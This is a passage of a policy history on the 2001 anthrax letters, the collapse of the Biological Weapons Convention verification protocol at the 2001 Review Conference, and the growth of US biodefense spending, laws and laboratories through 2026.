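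The committee also reported on samples from an unnamed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some of the samples gave inconsistent signs of Ames DNA, but nobody could grow the bacteria from them. The committee learned of this only at the end of its work and wanted a fuller review, including of the classified documents. It took no view on anyone's guilt.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, examined the genetic tests more closely in *Anthrax* (2014). It found them generally sound, but noted that the FBI had set no common standard for its four contractors and that one had skipped a key check. None of the contractors had calculated the statistical confidence of the results. Scientists also did not understand well enough how often such mutations arise in a laboratory. This gap is serious because a match is strong evidence only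 if it is unlikely to occur by chance.

One of the four tests missed its mutation 43 per cent of the time, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. Even if the other three tests worked perfectly, a culture from another laboratory that contained all four mutations would have a 43 per cent chance of looking like a mismatch. Such an error could hide another possible source, though it would not create a false match with Ivins's flask. The magazine's verdict, "deeply flawed", is harsher than that of GAO, which took no position on the FBI's conclusion.

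The strain and its laboratory origin are well established, and investigators found no evidence of a state sponsor. The scientific evidence indicates that the spores probably came from that flask but does not prove it. The case against Ivins rests on the flask and on evidence about his conduct that neither review assessed.

### Would the protocol have made a difference?

The draft protocol could not have stopped these letters, because it could not have been in force in time. Even if Washington had accepted Tóth's text in July 2001, the protocol could not have taken effect until at least two years after it opened for signature. If the negotiators had met Clinton's target of 1998, it might have taken effect around the end of 2000. The first declarations would then have arrived in mid-2001, leaving almost no time for visits before September.

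If the system had already been running for years, the United States would almost certainly have declared the Army institute as one of its larger biodefense facilities. Four visitors, arriving with two weeks' notice, would have found researchers keeping anthrax to develop vaccines, which Article I allows. They would have checked whether the institute's work matched its declaration, and on the FBI's account it did. They would have had no means of discovering what one employee did alone at night. The declared amounts would not have helped much either, because the draft asked only for broad ranges and a small theft would rarely move a stock from one range to the next.

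Under the draft protocol, the United States could probably have obtained an international field investigation after the attack. But the team would have had 30 people and 30 days, while the American investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work. Foreign investigators would have been more useful if Washington had accused Iraq, because other governments could then have heard from someone other than the accuser. Washington never had to make a formal case against Iraq over the letters.

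The draft protocol would have required countries to outlaw biological weapons work by private individuals. That requirement would have changed little in the United States, where prosecutors were preparing to charge Ivins under an existing law against using weapons of mass destruction.

The anthrax letters make a weak case against verification. The protocol's supporters were mainly worried about state programmes like those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, and a crime by one person in Maryland is no evidence about whether visits would have made such programmes harder to hide. Sceptics about treaties can reasonably argue that inspectors checking national declarations would have been looking in the wrong place for the sender, since someone willing to commit murder did not need a government's help and would not have cared what governments had promised one another.

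For people who already distrusted secret biodefense work, the case was instead a strong argument for letting outsiders into the laboratories. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the American biodefense programme, and its managers had failed to notice anything wrong. Ivins had tested his workplace for anthrax without permission, found it in his own area, cleaned it up and not reported it.

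The search for the sender is a better argument for national controls than for the protocol. Investigators asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who held the Ames strain and received a list of laboratories registered to work with anthrax, but nobody could guarantee that it was complete. They had to build their own list from transfer records, scientific papers, interviews and the subpoenaed inventories of more than 100 laboratories. In *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, Mauroni (2026), a former Pentagon analyst, writes that the country had no federal programme for "select agents", the official term for the most dangerous germs and toxins. Some rules did exist, and the government had recorded transfers of anthrax since 1997, but they had not produced a reliable register of who possessed it.

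A protocol might have helped indirectly, because a government that has to declare its laboratories every year needs to know what they hold. Preparing the declarations could have exposed gaps in the American records before 2001, although the draft's size limits and exemptions would still have left some laboratories out.

These conclusions would still hold if someone else with access to one of the American laboratories sent the letters. They would need revising if the anthrax came from a foreign government or a terrorist group abroad. National controls also have limits, since a complete register would have shortened the FBI's search but still listed Ivins as entitled to work with anthrax. Stopping him would have required colleagues or managers to notice how he was behaving and act on it.

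## How the Review Conference came to be suspended

President Bush announced the promised American alternatives to the protocol on 1 November, while investigators were still looking for the sender of the anthrax letters.

### The American proposals of 1 November

In *Statement on Strengthening the International Regime Against Biological Weapons* (2001), Bush asked all members of the Convention to take seven steps. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave more detail on 19 November in the *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference* (2001).

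| Proposal | Who would have to act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal laws against biological weapons work, with strong extradition rules | Each government; the laws would then bind individuals | No treaty duty to pass them |
| A UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks | States, which would have to admit inspectors if the UN secretary-general called for an inspection | Political commitment |
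| Procedures for handling doubts about compliance | The states concerned | Voluntary, by mutual consent |
| Better disease control and expert response teams | Governments, with the World Health Organization | Political commitment |
| National oversight of the security and genetic engineering of dangerous germs | Each government; its rules would then bind laboratories | No treaty duty to make them |
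| A code of ethical conduct | Bioscientists | None |
| Responsible study, use, modification and shipment of dangerous germs | Governments and laboratories | Depends on national rules |

A political commitment is a public promise without legal force, so none of the seven steps would have placed a state under a new treaty obligation. Michael Moodie, a former arms control official who agreed with the rejection of the protocol, told an Arms Control Association briefing on 16 November that Washington preferred commitments each government could carry out by itself, though it had not ruled out a binding agreement. He also pointed out that the package omitted the protocol's investigations of suspect facilities. Under the package, inspectors could investigate an outbreak or an alleged attack, but they could enter a suspected weapons laboratory only if the host government agreed.

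Elisa Harris, the former Clinton official, told the same briefing that much of the package already existed. The UN General Assembly had asked the secretary-general in 1987 to investigate reports of biological attacks, and experts had finished the guidelines in 1989. Article V of the Convention already committed members to consult one another about problems. The American version of the UN procedure included a promise to admit the inspectors, but Harris's larger complaint was that the procedure would be used only after someone had released a weapon.

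The criminal laws also had a gap. The Harvard Sussex Program, which had drafted a treaty to make biological weapons an international crime, described it in an editorial, *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC* (2001). If a scientist makes weapons for his own government and later travels abroad, his government has no wish to prosecute him, and the other country's laws generally do not cover what he did at home. An international treaty would let any member state prosecute or extradite him. Without one, national laws would work better against private criminals, such as the sender of the anthrax letters, than against people who work for a state that is breaking the Convention.

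### Bolton's opening speech

Bolton nevertheless spoke mainly about states that break the Convention when the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November, with Tóth as its president and 91 member states taking part. "I plan to name names," he told them, and he named six countries. He called the existence of Iraq's programme "beyond dispute". He said that North Korea had produced biological agents and might have turned them into weapons, and that Iran had probably done both. According to Bolton, Libya and Syria had programmes at the research stage, and Sudan was showing a growing interest in biological weapons. Only four of the six were full members of the Convention, because Syria had signed but not ratified it and Sudan had not joined. Bolton added that Washington would approach some other governments privately.

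He was more careful about the anthrax letters. He said that the United States did not yet know where they came from, though he raised the possibility that al-Qaeda had sought biological weapons with a state's help.

Bolton argued that the protocol would not have hampered either cheats or terrorists. A government with a secret programme would not have declared it, and the draft did not require it to. It could have continued the programme while publicly claiming to comply, which would have given it a "safe harbor" and everyone else a false sense of security. He called the protocol a "Maginot treaty", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

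Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) answered in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that no one could expect a state to declare an illegal programme under any treaty. They added that the same objection applied to the Convention itself, which the United States supported. Bolton also did not mention that the draft would have let a member request an investigation at an undeclared site. On terrorists, Pearson and colleagues noted that the draft would have required states to pass criminal laws, which Bolton himself had proposed as a remedy.

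Bolton told the conference that only one of his proposals, emergency help after a serious outbreak, had appeared in the draft protocol. Graham Pearson, who reported on the conference for the Harvard Sussex Program's bulletin, found that the draft had included all of them except the code of conduct. It certainly included two that Bolton said it lacked, criminal laws and investigations of outbreaks.

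His own objection also applied to his proposals, since a government that lied in its declarations could just as easily decline a voluntary visit or fail to enforce a law against its own scientists. At a press briefing that day, Bolton said nobody had claimed the proposals were perfect, and that the ideal was for states to do what they had promised. He thought national laws would work better than "seven more years of negotiation". Journalists asked whether the United States would take its accusations through the Convention's consultation procedure, as Cuba had done in 1997 with a complaint against the United States. Bolton replied that he saw no need to clarify them, because American information was good enough.

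Iran, Iraq and Libya rejected the charges the same day. Iraq's ambassador said he feared an American attack on the pretext of weapons concerns, according to Rissanen's *Left in Limbo* (2002). Many delegates were surprised that Bolton had named countries, although the United States and Britain had named the Soviet Union and Iraq in 1991, and several Western states had named them again in 1996. Graham Pearson saw an important difference from 1996, when separate inspection arrangements were already dealing with both accused countries.

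### How far the delegates had got

After Bolton's speech the conference was mostly calm. Nearly all the other governments regretted the failure of the protocol talks, but they disagreed about what to do next. Russia wanted the Ad Hoc Group to meet again in the first half of 2002, and Iran thought the group could finish within a year. China, Cuba, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan had resisted the move to Tóth's compromise text that spring but were now among the most eager to resume negotiations. Their enthusiasm is hard to judge, since they could call for negotiations without much risk that the United States would join them.

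The European Union said the group's mandate remained "fully in force" but did not ask for a meeting. Britain urged the others to put their disappointment aside. Most Western governments had in effect accepted that the group would not meet soon, and wanted only to avoid abolishing it. One diplomat described the issue to Rissanen as a "Sleeping Beauty" and said everyone, including the Americans, understood that it was safer not to wake it.

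The anthrax letters came up repeatedly. On 21 November, when independent organisations addressed the delegates, the Federation of American Scientists said the anthrax had almost certainly come from an American defense laboratory. The remark caused a stir, especially in the American delegation.

The conference's main task was to produce a final declaration, in which members review each article of the Convention and set out what they agree to do. The declaration has political but not legal force. Governments submitted 71 proposals for it, compared with 38 in 1996. The United States made 12, Iran 11 and the European Union 10. Munir Akram, the Pakistani ambassador, chaired the Drafting Committee. Other ambassadors sought compromises on individual topics, while Tóth took on the future of the Ad Hoc Group and what meetings should follow the conference.

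On the evening of 3 December, the European Union proposed annual meetings and groups of government experts, without mentioning the Ad Hoc Group. Moderate developing countries liked the proposal. China, Cuba and Libya reportedly complained about the omission, while the United States feared that the expert groups might become another way to reopen the protocol talks. A day later, Tóth proposed a version that would have allowed the annual meetings to negotiate a legally binding document. By the afternoon of 6 December, delegates were considering milder wording, reportedly from China, to express regret that members had not yet strengthened the Convention and to reaffirm that goal.

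Akram issued the first complete draft at noon that day. It showed full agreement on the preamble but on only five of the Convention's fifteen articles, including those on destroying old stocks, withdrawal from the treaty and official languages. Delegates worked until midnight and still had nine disputes to settle on the last day. The three largest were over compliance, the Ad Hoc Group and future meetings. The others included export controls, a European plan for an investigation mechanism and the wording on the anthrax letters.

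Progress on 7 December was faster than this list suggests. Tóth reported in the morning that 75 per cent of the declaration was settled, and later put the figure at 95 per cent. According to Graham Pearson, delegates had agreed on the text for the first eleven articles by late afternoon. No draft from after that morning exists to confirm this, and the morning draft still had gaps on export guidelines, compliance and investigations. The percentages also measure only how much of the text was settled, and the unsettled part included the hardest questions.

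Much of the agreed text suited the United States. It called for criminal laws, national controls on dangerous germs and codes of conduct for scientists, and it condemned the use of "all biological agents or toxins, including anthrax, as tools of terrorism". It also omitted a sentence from the 1996 declaration recognising that effective verification could reinforce the Convention.

Even on compliance, the two sides were moving closer. The United States had wanted the declaration to call on violators to end their weapons programmes, and Iran had led the opposition. On Friday morning the Americans offered to express only "grave concern" that compliance was in doubt in certain cases. Key countries discussed this during the day, and Rissanen's *Anger After The Ambush* reported encouraging progress.

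### The last afternoon

Late that afternoon, the American delegation presented a new text for the section on future meetings. Under its third paragraph, the conference would decide that "the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate are hereby terminated". In the group's place, members would meet every year from November 2002 to assess how well they were carrying out the measures in the declaration and to consider new ones. They could ask experts to study particular matters after each meeting, but the experts "will not negotiate measures" and could report only by consensus.

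The annual meetings were a real concession, because the United States had earlier appeared to want only one meeting before the next Review Conference in 2006. They were also close to what the European Union had asked for on 3 December. But the ban on negotiation removed what many governments most wanted from future meetings, and in return for the meetings they would have to formally end a process that most of them still hoped to revive.

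Reports differ on how late the text arrived. Rissanen and Graham Pearson, who both followed the conference closely, say it came less than two hours before the scheduled end. Dawn's *US forces suspension of germ war agreement* gives one hour, and the Associated Press story in CBS News' *U.S. Bioweapons Talks Shocker* gives "just minutes". Under the BWC Fifth Review Conference's rules, delegates normally had to receive a new proposal 24 hours before discussing it, unless the conference decided otherwise.

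Bolton denied that the proposal was a surprise. "This is the last day, and that's when you negotiate," he told reporters, adding that the United States had "foreshadowed for weeks that this was coming". Officials in Geneva disagreed when they spoke to Brugger for *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. One said that Washington had never before publicly made clear that it wanted to terminate the mandate. A European official called the proposal "out of the blue" and said that the Americans had not mentioned it at a meeting of Western countries earlier that day.

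Each account has some support. At his briefing on 19 November, Bolton had said that the United States wanted to get away from both the protocol and the Ad Hoc Group, so other governments knew his opinion of the group. But the original American proposals for the declaration did not mention the group, and nothing on record from the following weeks shows the United States asking the conference to abolish it. Allies who knew Bolton's opinion could still reasonably have expected the United States to give them some notice before it demanded the group's abolition.

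Delegates from every regional group objected. Rakesh Sood, the Indian ambassador, said many of them used almost the same words, "completely unacceptable". Akram's committee broke off so that the regional groups could meet. The European delegates were reportedly so angry that they met on their own instead of with the Western Group, while other close allies confronted the Americans. One European official called the failure to raise the idea earlier "treacherous" and "sabotage".

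A State Department official gave Brugger a different account, in which the dispute over compliance was the obstacle to a declaration. According to the official, some European and Non-Aligned states knew that the conference was in trouble over compliance and technology transfers, and used the American proposal as an excuse to close it and blame Washington. Both disputes were still open in the morning draft, so the declaration might well have failed anyway. But the American proposal arrived while negotiators were making progress on compliance, and it made the outcome of those talks irrelevant.

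The United States also gained no obvious benefit by risking a declaration that endorsed many of its own ideas. Rissanen heard rumours that the delegation's State Department and Pentagon members disagreed about tactics. According to one theory, the Pentagon would accept annual meetings only if the Ad Hoc Group was ended. This would explain why the proposal combined a concession with a demand that others were sure to refuse, but it remains a rumour. The State Department official called the conference a success because it had drawn attention to violations.

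### Why the conference adjourned

The delegates could adopt a declaration only by consensus. The United States objected to keeping the Ad Hoc Group, and almost everyone else objected to abolishing it, so they could not adopt a declaration that did either.

The rules allowed a vote as a last resort. Tóth would have had to postpone it for 48 hours while he kept looking for agreement, which would have taken the conference past its scheduled end. The text would then have needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 61 if all 91 participants voted. Graham Pearson counted more than 50 like-minded states, mostly supporters of Tóth's draft protocol. Many Non-Aligned countries also wanted to keep the group. Together they could probably have won, but a vote would not have brought the United States back to the negotiations.

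Ending the conference without a declaration would have left the text agreed over three weeks with no obvious future. After the regional groups had met, the conference therefore decided by consensus, with American agreement, to adjourn until 11 November 2002. "Too little time has elapsed since the anthrax incident," Tóth told reporters when he explained the pause. He hoped that governments would have digested its significance by the following November, and suggested that in the meantime they could use the draft as a guide and begin to carry out some of its ideas.

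The adjournment also left the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate in force, because the decision of 7 December dealt only with when the Review Conference would resume. The resumed session did not end the mandate either. But the group had no meetings planned, and it could not usefully negotiate without the United States. The consensus rule that had stopped the United States from abolishing the mandate also allowed it to block any agreement the group might reach.

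Some governments thought the dormant mandate was worth keeping. They told reporters they wanted to leave the protocol untouched in case the United States one day changed its mind. Negotiators could then resume work under the 1994 terms. If the mandate had ended, members would first have had to agree on a new one, which would have reopened the old bargain over compliance and trade.

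## Where the money and the laws went

On 10 January 2002, five weeks after the Review Conference adjourned, President Bush signed a bioterrorism appropriation of $2.9 billion. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, including disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Much more money followed, along with laws that put American laboratories under closer supervision.

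American biodefense began before the letters. In *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, Clarke (1999), who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, dates the first national effort to 1998. He mentions that officials had been alarmed by Iraq, which seemed to be hiding a biological weapons programme, and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The modest programme grew several times larger because of the 2001 attacks.

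### How much the government spent

The totals below come from *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The last column shows funding for biodefense research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and comes from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). American fiscal years begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2001 ended 12 days after the first anthrax letters were postmarked.

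| Fiscal year | Federal biodefense, $ million | Without Project BioShield | NIAID biodefense research, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 1,327 | 42 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 4,970 | 187 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 5,604 | 1,162 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | 6,321 | 1,600 |
| 2005 | 9,509 | 7,040 | 1,658 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 6,722 | 1,664 (estimate) |

Congress gave Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs, several years' money at once, which explains most of the 2005 peak. The 2001 total includes $175 million for the Postal Service, almost certainly emergency money released after the letters. Excluding the Postal Service, spending rose from about $1.2 billion in 2001 to $4.4 billion the next year.

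The center counted spending by 11 departments and agencies, including the military's biodefense work, but left out pandemic influenza. When it could not separate biological work from chemical or radiological work, it usually counted the whole programme. It also had to estimate much of the Department of Homeland Security's spending, because the department's budget documents contradicted one another.

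A second series covers only civilian biodefense. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts this spending at $24.4 billion for 2001 to 2005, while the center's figures for those years total $28.6 billion. The center's additional military programmes and its figures for the Postal Service roughly account for the difference. An earlier article in the civilian series gave $414 million for 2001 and about $7.6 billion for 2005, an eighteenfold rise. That comparison exaggerates the lasting change, since the 2005 figure includes BioShield's money and the 2001 figure omits most military work.

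After the first surge, civilian biodefense spending, excluding BioShield, stayed between $5.4 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013. The total for 2001 to 2013 was about $72 billion. Sell and Watson classified most of this as money for programmes that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infection or preparing hospitals for disasters. Including the 2014 request, only about 18 per cent went to programmes that dealt solely with biological attacks.

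Very little went to stopping other countries or groups from acquiring weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put prevention at $874 million of the $48 billion spent or requested from 2001 to 2008, or less than 2 per cent. Most of this paid for cooperation with laboratories and former weapons scientists, mainly in the former Soviet Union. The rest went to export controls and the registration of American laboratories.

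Nobody planned this spending as a single budget. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials, complained in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) that departments still requested money separately. GAO has reported problems with leadership and coordination across biodefense since 2009.

### What the research money bought

NIAID changed more than any other agency. Biodefense rose from 2 per cent of its budget in 2001 to 39 per cent in 2005. According to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, NIAID's own account of the period, the institute funded eight regional research centres, two national high-security laboratories and nine regional ones. Researchers sequenced the genomes of all the agents that officials considered most dangerous.

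In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter in *Science* arguing that biodefense was drawing money and people away from more important diseases. They calculated that grants for work on likely weapons agents had risen from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 since 2001, while grants for other disease-causing microorganisms had fallen by 27 per cent.

NIAID replied that the biodefense money was additional, and that the administration would have given it to another agency if not to NIH. The institute's other spending had grown by more than half since 2000. It also criticized the letter for covering only four of the 30 review panels that handled grants in bacterial physiology and for comparing a five-year period with a shorter one.

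NIAID's figures refute the claim of a general collapse but leave some basis for the complaint. The institute's non-biodefense grants fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which it attributed to the rising cost of each grant and a flattening budget. The signatories could still reasonably ask whether anthrax deserved so much of the new money when tuberculosis and drug-resistant bacteria killed far more people.

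### The USA PATRIOT Act and the select agent rules

Bush signed the first new law, the USA PATRIOT Act, on 26 October 2001, three weeks after Robert Stevens's death. The act made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful work could not reasonably justify. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the owner meant to use the agent as a weapon. The wording resembles the purpose test in Article I of the Convention, but the act applies to individuals, who can go to prison for up to ten years.

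The act also restricted who could handle the germs and toxins on the select agent list. It barred people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, anyone a court had committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that Washington regarded as sponsors of terrorism. The act provided no separate funding for these restrictions.

The act did not create a register. The 1997 rules covered only laboratories that sent or received select agents, so one that merely kept an old collection in its freezer could remain unregistered. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 12 June 2002 required such laboratories to register too. It was mainly a spending law, with $4.6 billion for purposes such as medical stockpiles and the security of water supplies, according to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness.

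Under the rules that followed, a laboratory must register with the health or agriculture department before it can hold a select agent. It must also keep an inventory, restrict access, write a security plan and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Federal inspectors visit the laboratories and can examine their records, which gives them considerably more power than the draft protocol would have given international visitors.

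The two departments' select agent programmes were the measure closest to the problem the letters had exposed, and they were cheap. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated their cost at about $8 million a year in the mid-2000s.

The rules gave investigators a list of laboratories and people to start from, but they did not guarantee that a laboratory knew what it had. In 2009 the Army institute at Fort Detrick suspended most of its research to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials not listed in its database. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax that was supposed to be dead. The shipments went to laboratories in every American state and several foreign countries.

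The checks on staff had a different weakness. They looked for disqualifying records, and Ivins kept his access under them for several years. In 2012 the government added a requirement to assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and to keep watching them for warning signs. This addresses the insider problem more directly, but it relies on colleagues to report one another.

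### The smallpox vaccination campaign

On 13 December 2002 Bush announced a plan to vaccinate troops and civilian emergency workers against smallpox, which had no connection with the letters. The disease had disappeared from nature in the 1970s, but officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have obtained the virus. The first civilian stage was to cover about 500,000 people who would treat or investigate the first cases. A second stage was to raise the total to as many as 10 million.

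Congress had provided $612 million in special smallpox funds for 2002 and 2003, and the government bought enough vaccine for the whole population. Persuading people to take it was harder, because the old live-virus vaccine could cause serious side effects and at first there was no compensation fund for volunteers who fell ill. Congress added one in April 2003, three months after vaccinations began. By then doctors had reported unexpected cases of heart inflammation, and invading forces had found no smallpox in Iraq.

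Fewer than 40,000 civilians had received the vaccine when the campaign wound down later that year, about 8 per cent of the first target and 0.4 per cent of the second. The armed forces, which could order vaccination, vaccinated more than 400,000 people in the first half of 2003. *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, noted that a government list of biodefense achievements did not mention the civilian campaign.

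### BioWatch and the national analysis centre

The government launched BioWatch in early 2003 to detect an airborne attack before people fell ill. Samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas draw air through filters. Workers collect the filters, usually once a day, and laboratories test them for the DNA of a few dangerous agents. A result can take until a day and a half after a release. From 2007 to 2013, the system cost between $78 million and $115 million a year to run.

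BioWatch produced 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, all from microorganisms living naturally in the environment. Because no attack occurred in that period, this record does not show how well the system would detect one. Government auditors concluded in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security could not reliably say how large an attack would have to be for BioWatch to detect it. The department had cancelled a faster automatic version in 2014.

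Outdoor samplers would probably not have detected the anthrax letters either. The Postal Service installed a separate set of detectors in its sorting centres that was suited to attacks by mail. The Postal Service received about $1.3 billion in biodefense money between 2001 and 2005.

The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, also at Fort Detrick, has two main jobs. One part examines evidence for criminal investigations, which gives the FBI a permanent laboratory for work that it had to divide among contractors after the letters. The other part studies what particular agents could do in an attack, so officials can decide which defenses to buy. Congress began funding the center in 2003. Sell and Watson count $188 million for construction through 2009 and around $30 million a year for operations after that.

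### Project BioShield

A drug company has little reason to develop a treatment for inhaled anthrax, because almost nobody catches the disease. Project BioShield, which Bush signed into law on 21 July 2004, was supposed to solve this by guaranteeing a buyer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases. The law also let NIH award some research contracts faster and the government authorise unapproved medical products in an emergency.

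In 2004 the government made its largest early purchase, an $878 million contract for a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small Californian company. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract on 19 December 2006. BioShield generally paid only when a company delivered a product, so a small firm had to find its own money for the most expensive years of development.

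Congress responded by creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies during those years. By mid-2007, BioShield had committed about $1 billion to products against anthrax and botulinum toxin. That June, the government also ordered 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic for $500 million. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of medical stockpiles, later counted 11 new products in the national stockpile but called BioShield's success a matter of considerable debate.

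Some of this was useful in natural epidemics. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread in 2022, health workers gave Americans more than a million doses of the Danish vaccine. But when the outbreak began, most of the stockpiled doses had expired, and only a few thousand in the country were ready for use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators used emergency powers from the BioShield law to release tests and vaccines before full approval.

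In 2020, the stockpile held only a small fraction of the masks that hospitals needed. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for much of the previous decade. Preparing for another anthrax attack had therefore left less money to prepare for a pandemic, which was more likely.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures are not directly comparable with the older series. *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, reports $6.7 billion for medical countermeasures and related work in fiscal 2025, of which NIH received $2.9 billion. The total covers four civilian health agencies and includes pandemic influenza and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. It excludes military programmes and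 most of the other departments in the earlier counts.

Three of the programmes have their own budget lines, which ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* sets out:

| Programme | 2025, $ million | 2026 enacted, $ million | 2027 request, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |

About $105 million of BARDA's proposed cut is a transfer of salaries to another budget line, but most of the cut would reduce funding. Congress may not agree to it. For 2026 the president requested $1.78 billion for BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza together, and Congress provided $2.21 billion.

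ASPR estimates that the four agencies need $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, twice what they would receive at the level proposed for 2026. The agencies that would get the money made the estimate, and they did not have to weigh it against other priorities. ASPR also credits BARDA's investments with 110 regulatory approvals by March 2026. This count measures output and includes products for influenza and other natural diseases. A recent BioShield purchase shows how far the programme has moved from its origins. CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats* reported that BioShield had spent $37 million on an antibiotic that hospitals use against drug-resistant infections.

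NIAID, the main beneficiary of the surge in biodefense funding after 2001, is moving away from biodefense. According to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, managers told staff in 2026 to remove the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages, and employees expected less research on both topics. The institute's total budget was about $6.5 billion in 2026, and the president proposed about $4.75 billion for 2027, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page*.

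Some of the remaining money may go through the military. The Department of War's 2026 *Interagency Agreement* with NIH allows NIH to transfer funds to the department (formerly the Department of Defense), which would then award contracts for drugs, diagnostics and protective equipment. NIH keeps the final say over products for civilians. In September, *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use* (Gould, 2026) reported that Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, had called it "outrageous" to divert money from disease research.

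### More laboratories, more insiders

The United States responded to the anthrax letters by building more biodefense laboratories, although the attack had come from inside one if the FBI identified the right man. By 2007 the government had spent or requested about $1.9 billion to build or improve at least 20 high-containment facilities. Seven were new laboratories at the highest safety level, where staff work with viruses such as Ebola. A few years later, about 15,000 people had clearance to work with select agents.

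Critics argued that building more laboratories increased the danger it was meant to reduce. Each new laboratory holds material that someone could steal and trains people who would know how to use it. If the proportion of dangerous people stays the same, doubling the number with access doubles the expected number of dangerous insiders. Better screening could offset this, but the FBI's checks would have missed anyone with a clean record. More laboratories also mean more accidents. In 2006, Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a disease of livestock, from a select agent. It later paid a $1 million penalty.

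Defenders of the expansion replied that it should be compared with the situation before 2001, when the government did not know who held anthrax. The new staff had passed checks that earlier researchers had not, and they worked in better-protected buildings. NIAID also argued that the expansion prepared the country for natural outbreaks, because scientists who study one pathogen can switch to another, as influenza researchers did when SARS appeared in 2003.

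The defenders are right that the old system was lax, and their point about natural disease has held up well. But neither point rebuts the argument about the size of the workforce. The country could have registered every laboratory and checked every researcher without adding so many people. No one knows how much extra risk the expansion created, because insider attacks are too rare to estimate a rate. The United States has had no second attack like the anthrax letters, which is mildly reassuring but consistent with a wide range of risks.

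The other criticism was that the work would look like weapons development to other governments. In 2004 the former ambassador James Leonard, the former UN inspector Richard Spertzel and the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg gave this warning about the plans for the new centre at Fort Detrick. Studying an attack realistically can involve growing an agent, modifying it and testing how it spreads, which are also steps in developing a weapon. The three also thought Washington would accuse any rival that did the same.

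Officials answered that they could not choose defenses without knowing what an attacker could do, and that lawyers and scientists reviewed the projects for compliance with the Convention. But the reviewers worked for the same government as the researchers, and other countries could not check the reviewers' conclusions. The secret projects before the attacks had raised the same problem on a much smaller scale.

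### Agreements with other governments

The United States worked with other governments on several measures after 2001, so its response was not entirely unilateral. It did so mostly in groups whose members it could help choose, or in the Security Council, where it has a veto.

On 7 November 2001, while investigators were still tracing the letters, health ministers from the G7 countries and Mexico met in Ottawa with the European Commission and founded the Global Health Security Initiative. It coordinates plans for smallpox and other emergencies, links laboratories and lets officials warn one another quickly. Members take part voluntarily, and the initiative deals with the consequences of an attack, whoever carried it out.

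In June 2002 the Australia Group tightened its export controls. Members agreed to require licences for exporting fermenters with a capacity of 20 litres or more, down from 100 litres. They also agreed to control transfers of knowledge as well as goods. A new "catch-all" rule required exporters to get a licence for unlisted items if their government warned that the buyer might want them for weapons. These changes strengthened the system that Iran, India, Pakistan and China had opposed in the protocol talks, without offering them anything in return.

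The United States also expanded its work inside foreign laboratories. Defense Department spending on reducing biological threats abroad rose from $12 million in 2001 to $70 million in 2006, and Sell and Watson put the successor programme at $241 million in 2013. American experts helped secure dangerous collections and employ former weapons scientists, so they sometimes saw facilities they could not have entered under any treaty. But they entered as partners at the host's invitation. By 2007 the department was scaling back its work in Russia, the country whose past programme worried it most, because Russia would not cooperate.

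The measure with the widest reach was Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. It bars every state from helping terrorists and other non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such activity, secure dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, these duties also bind countries that have not joined the Convention.

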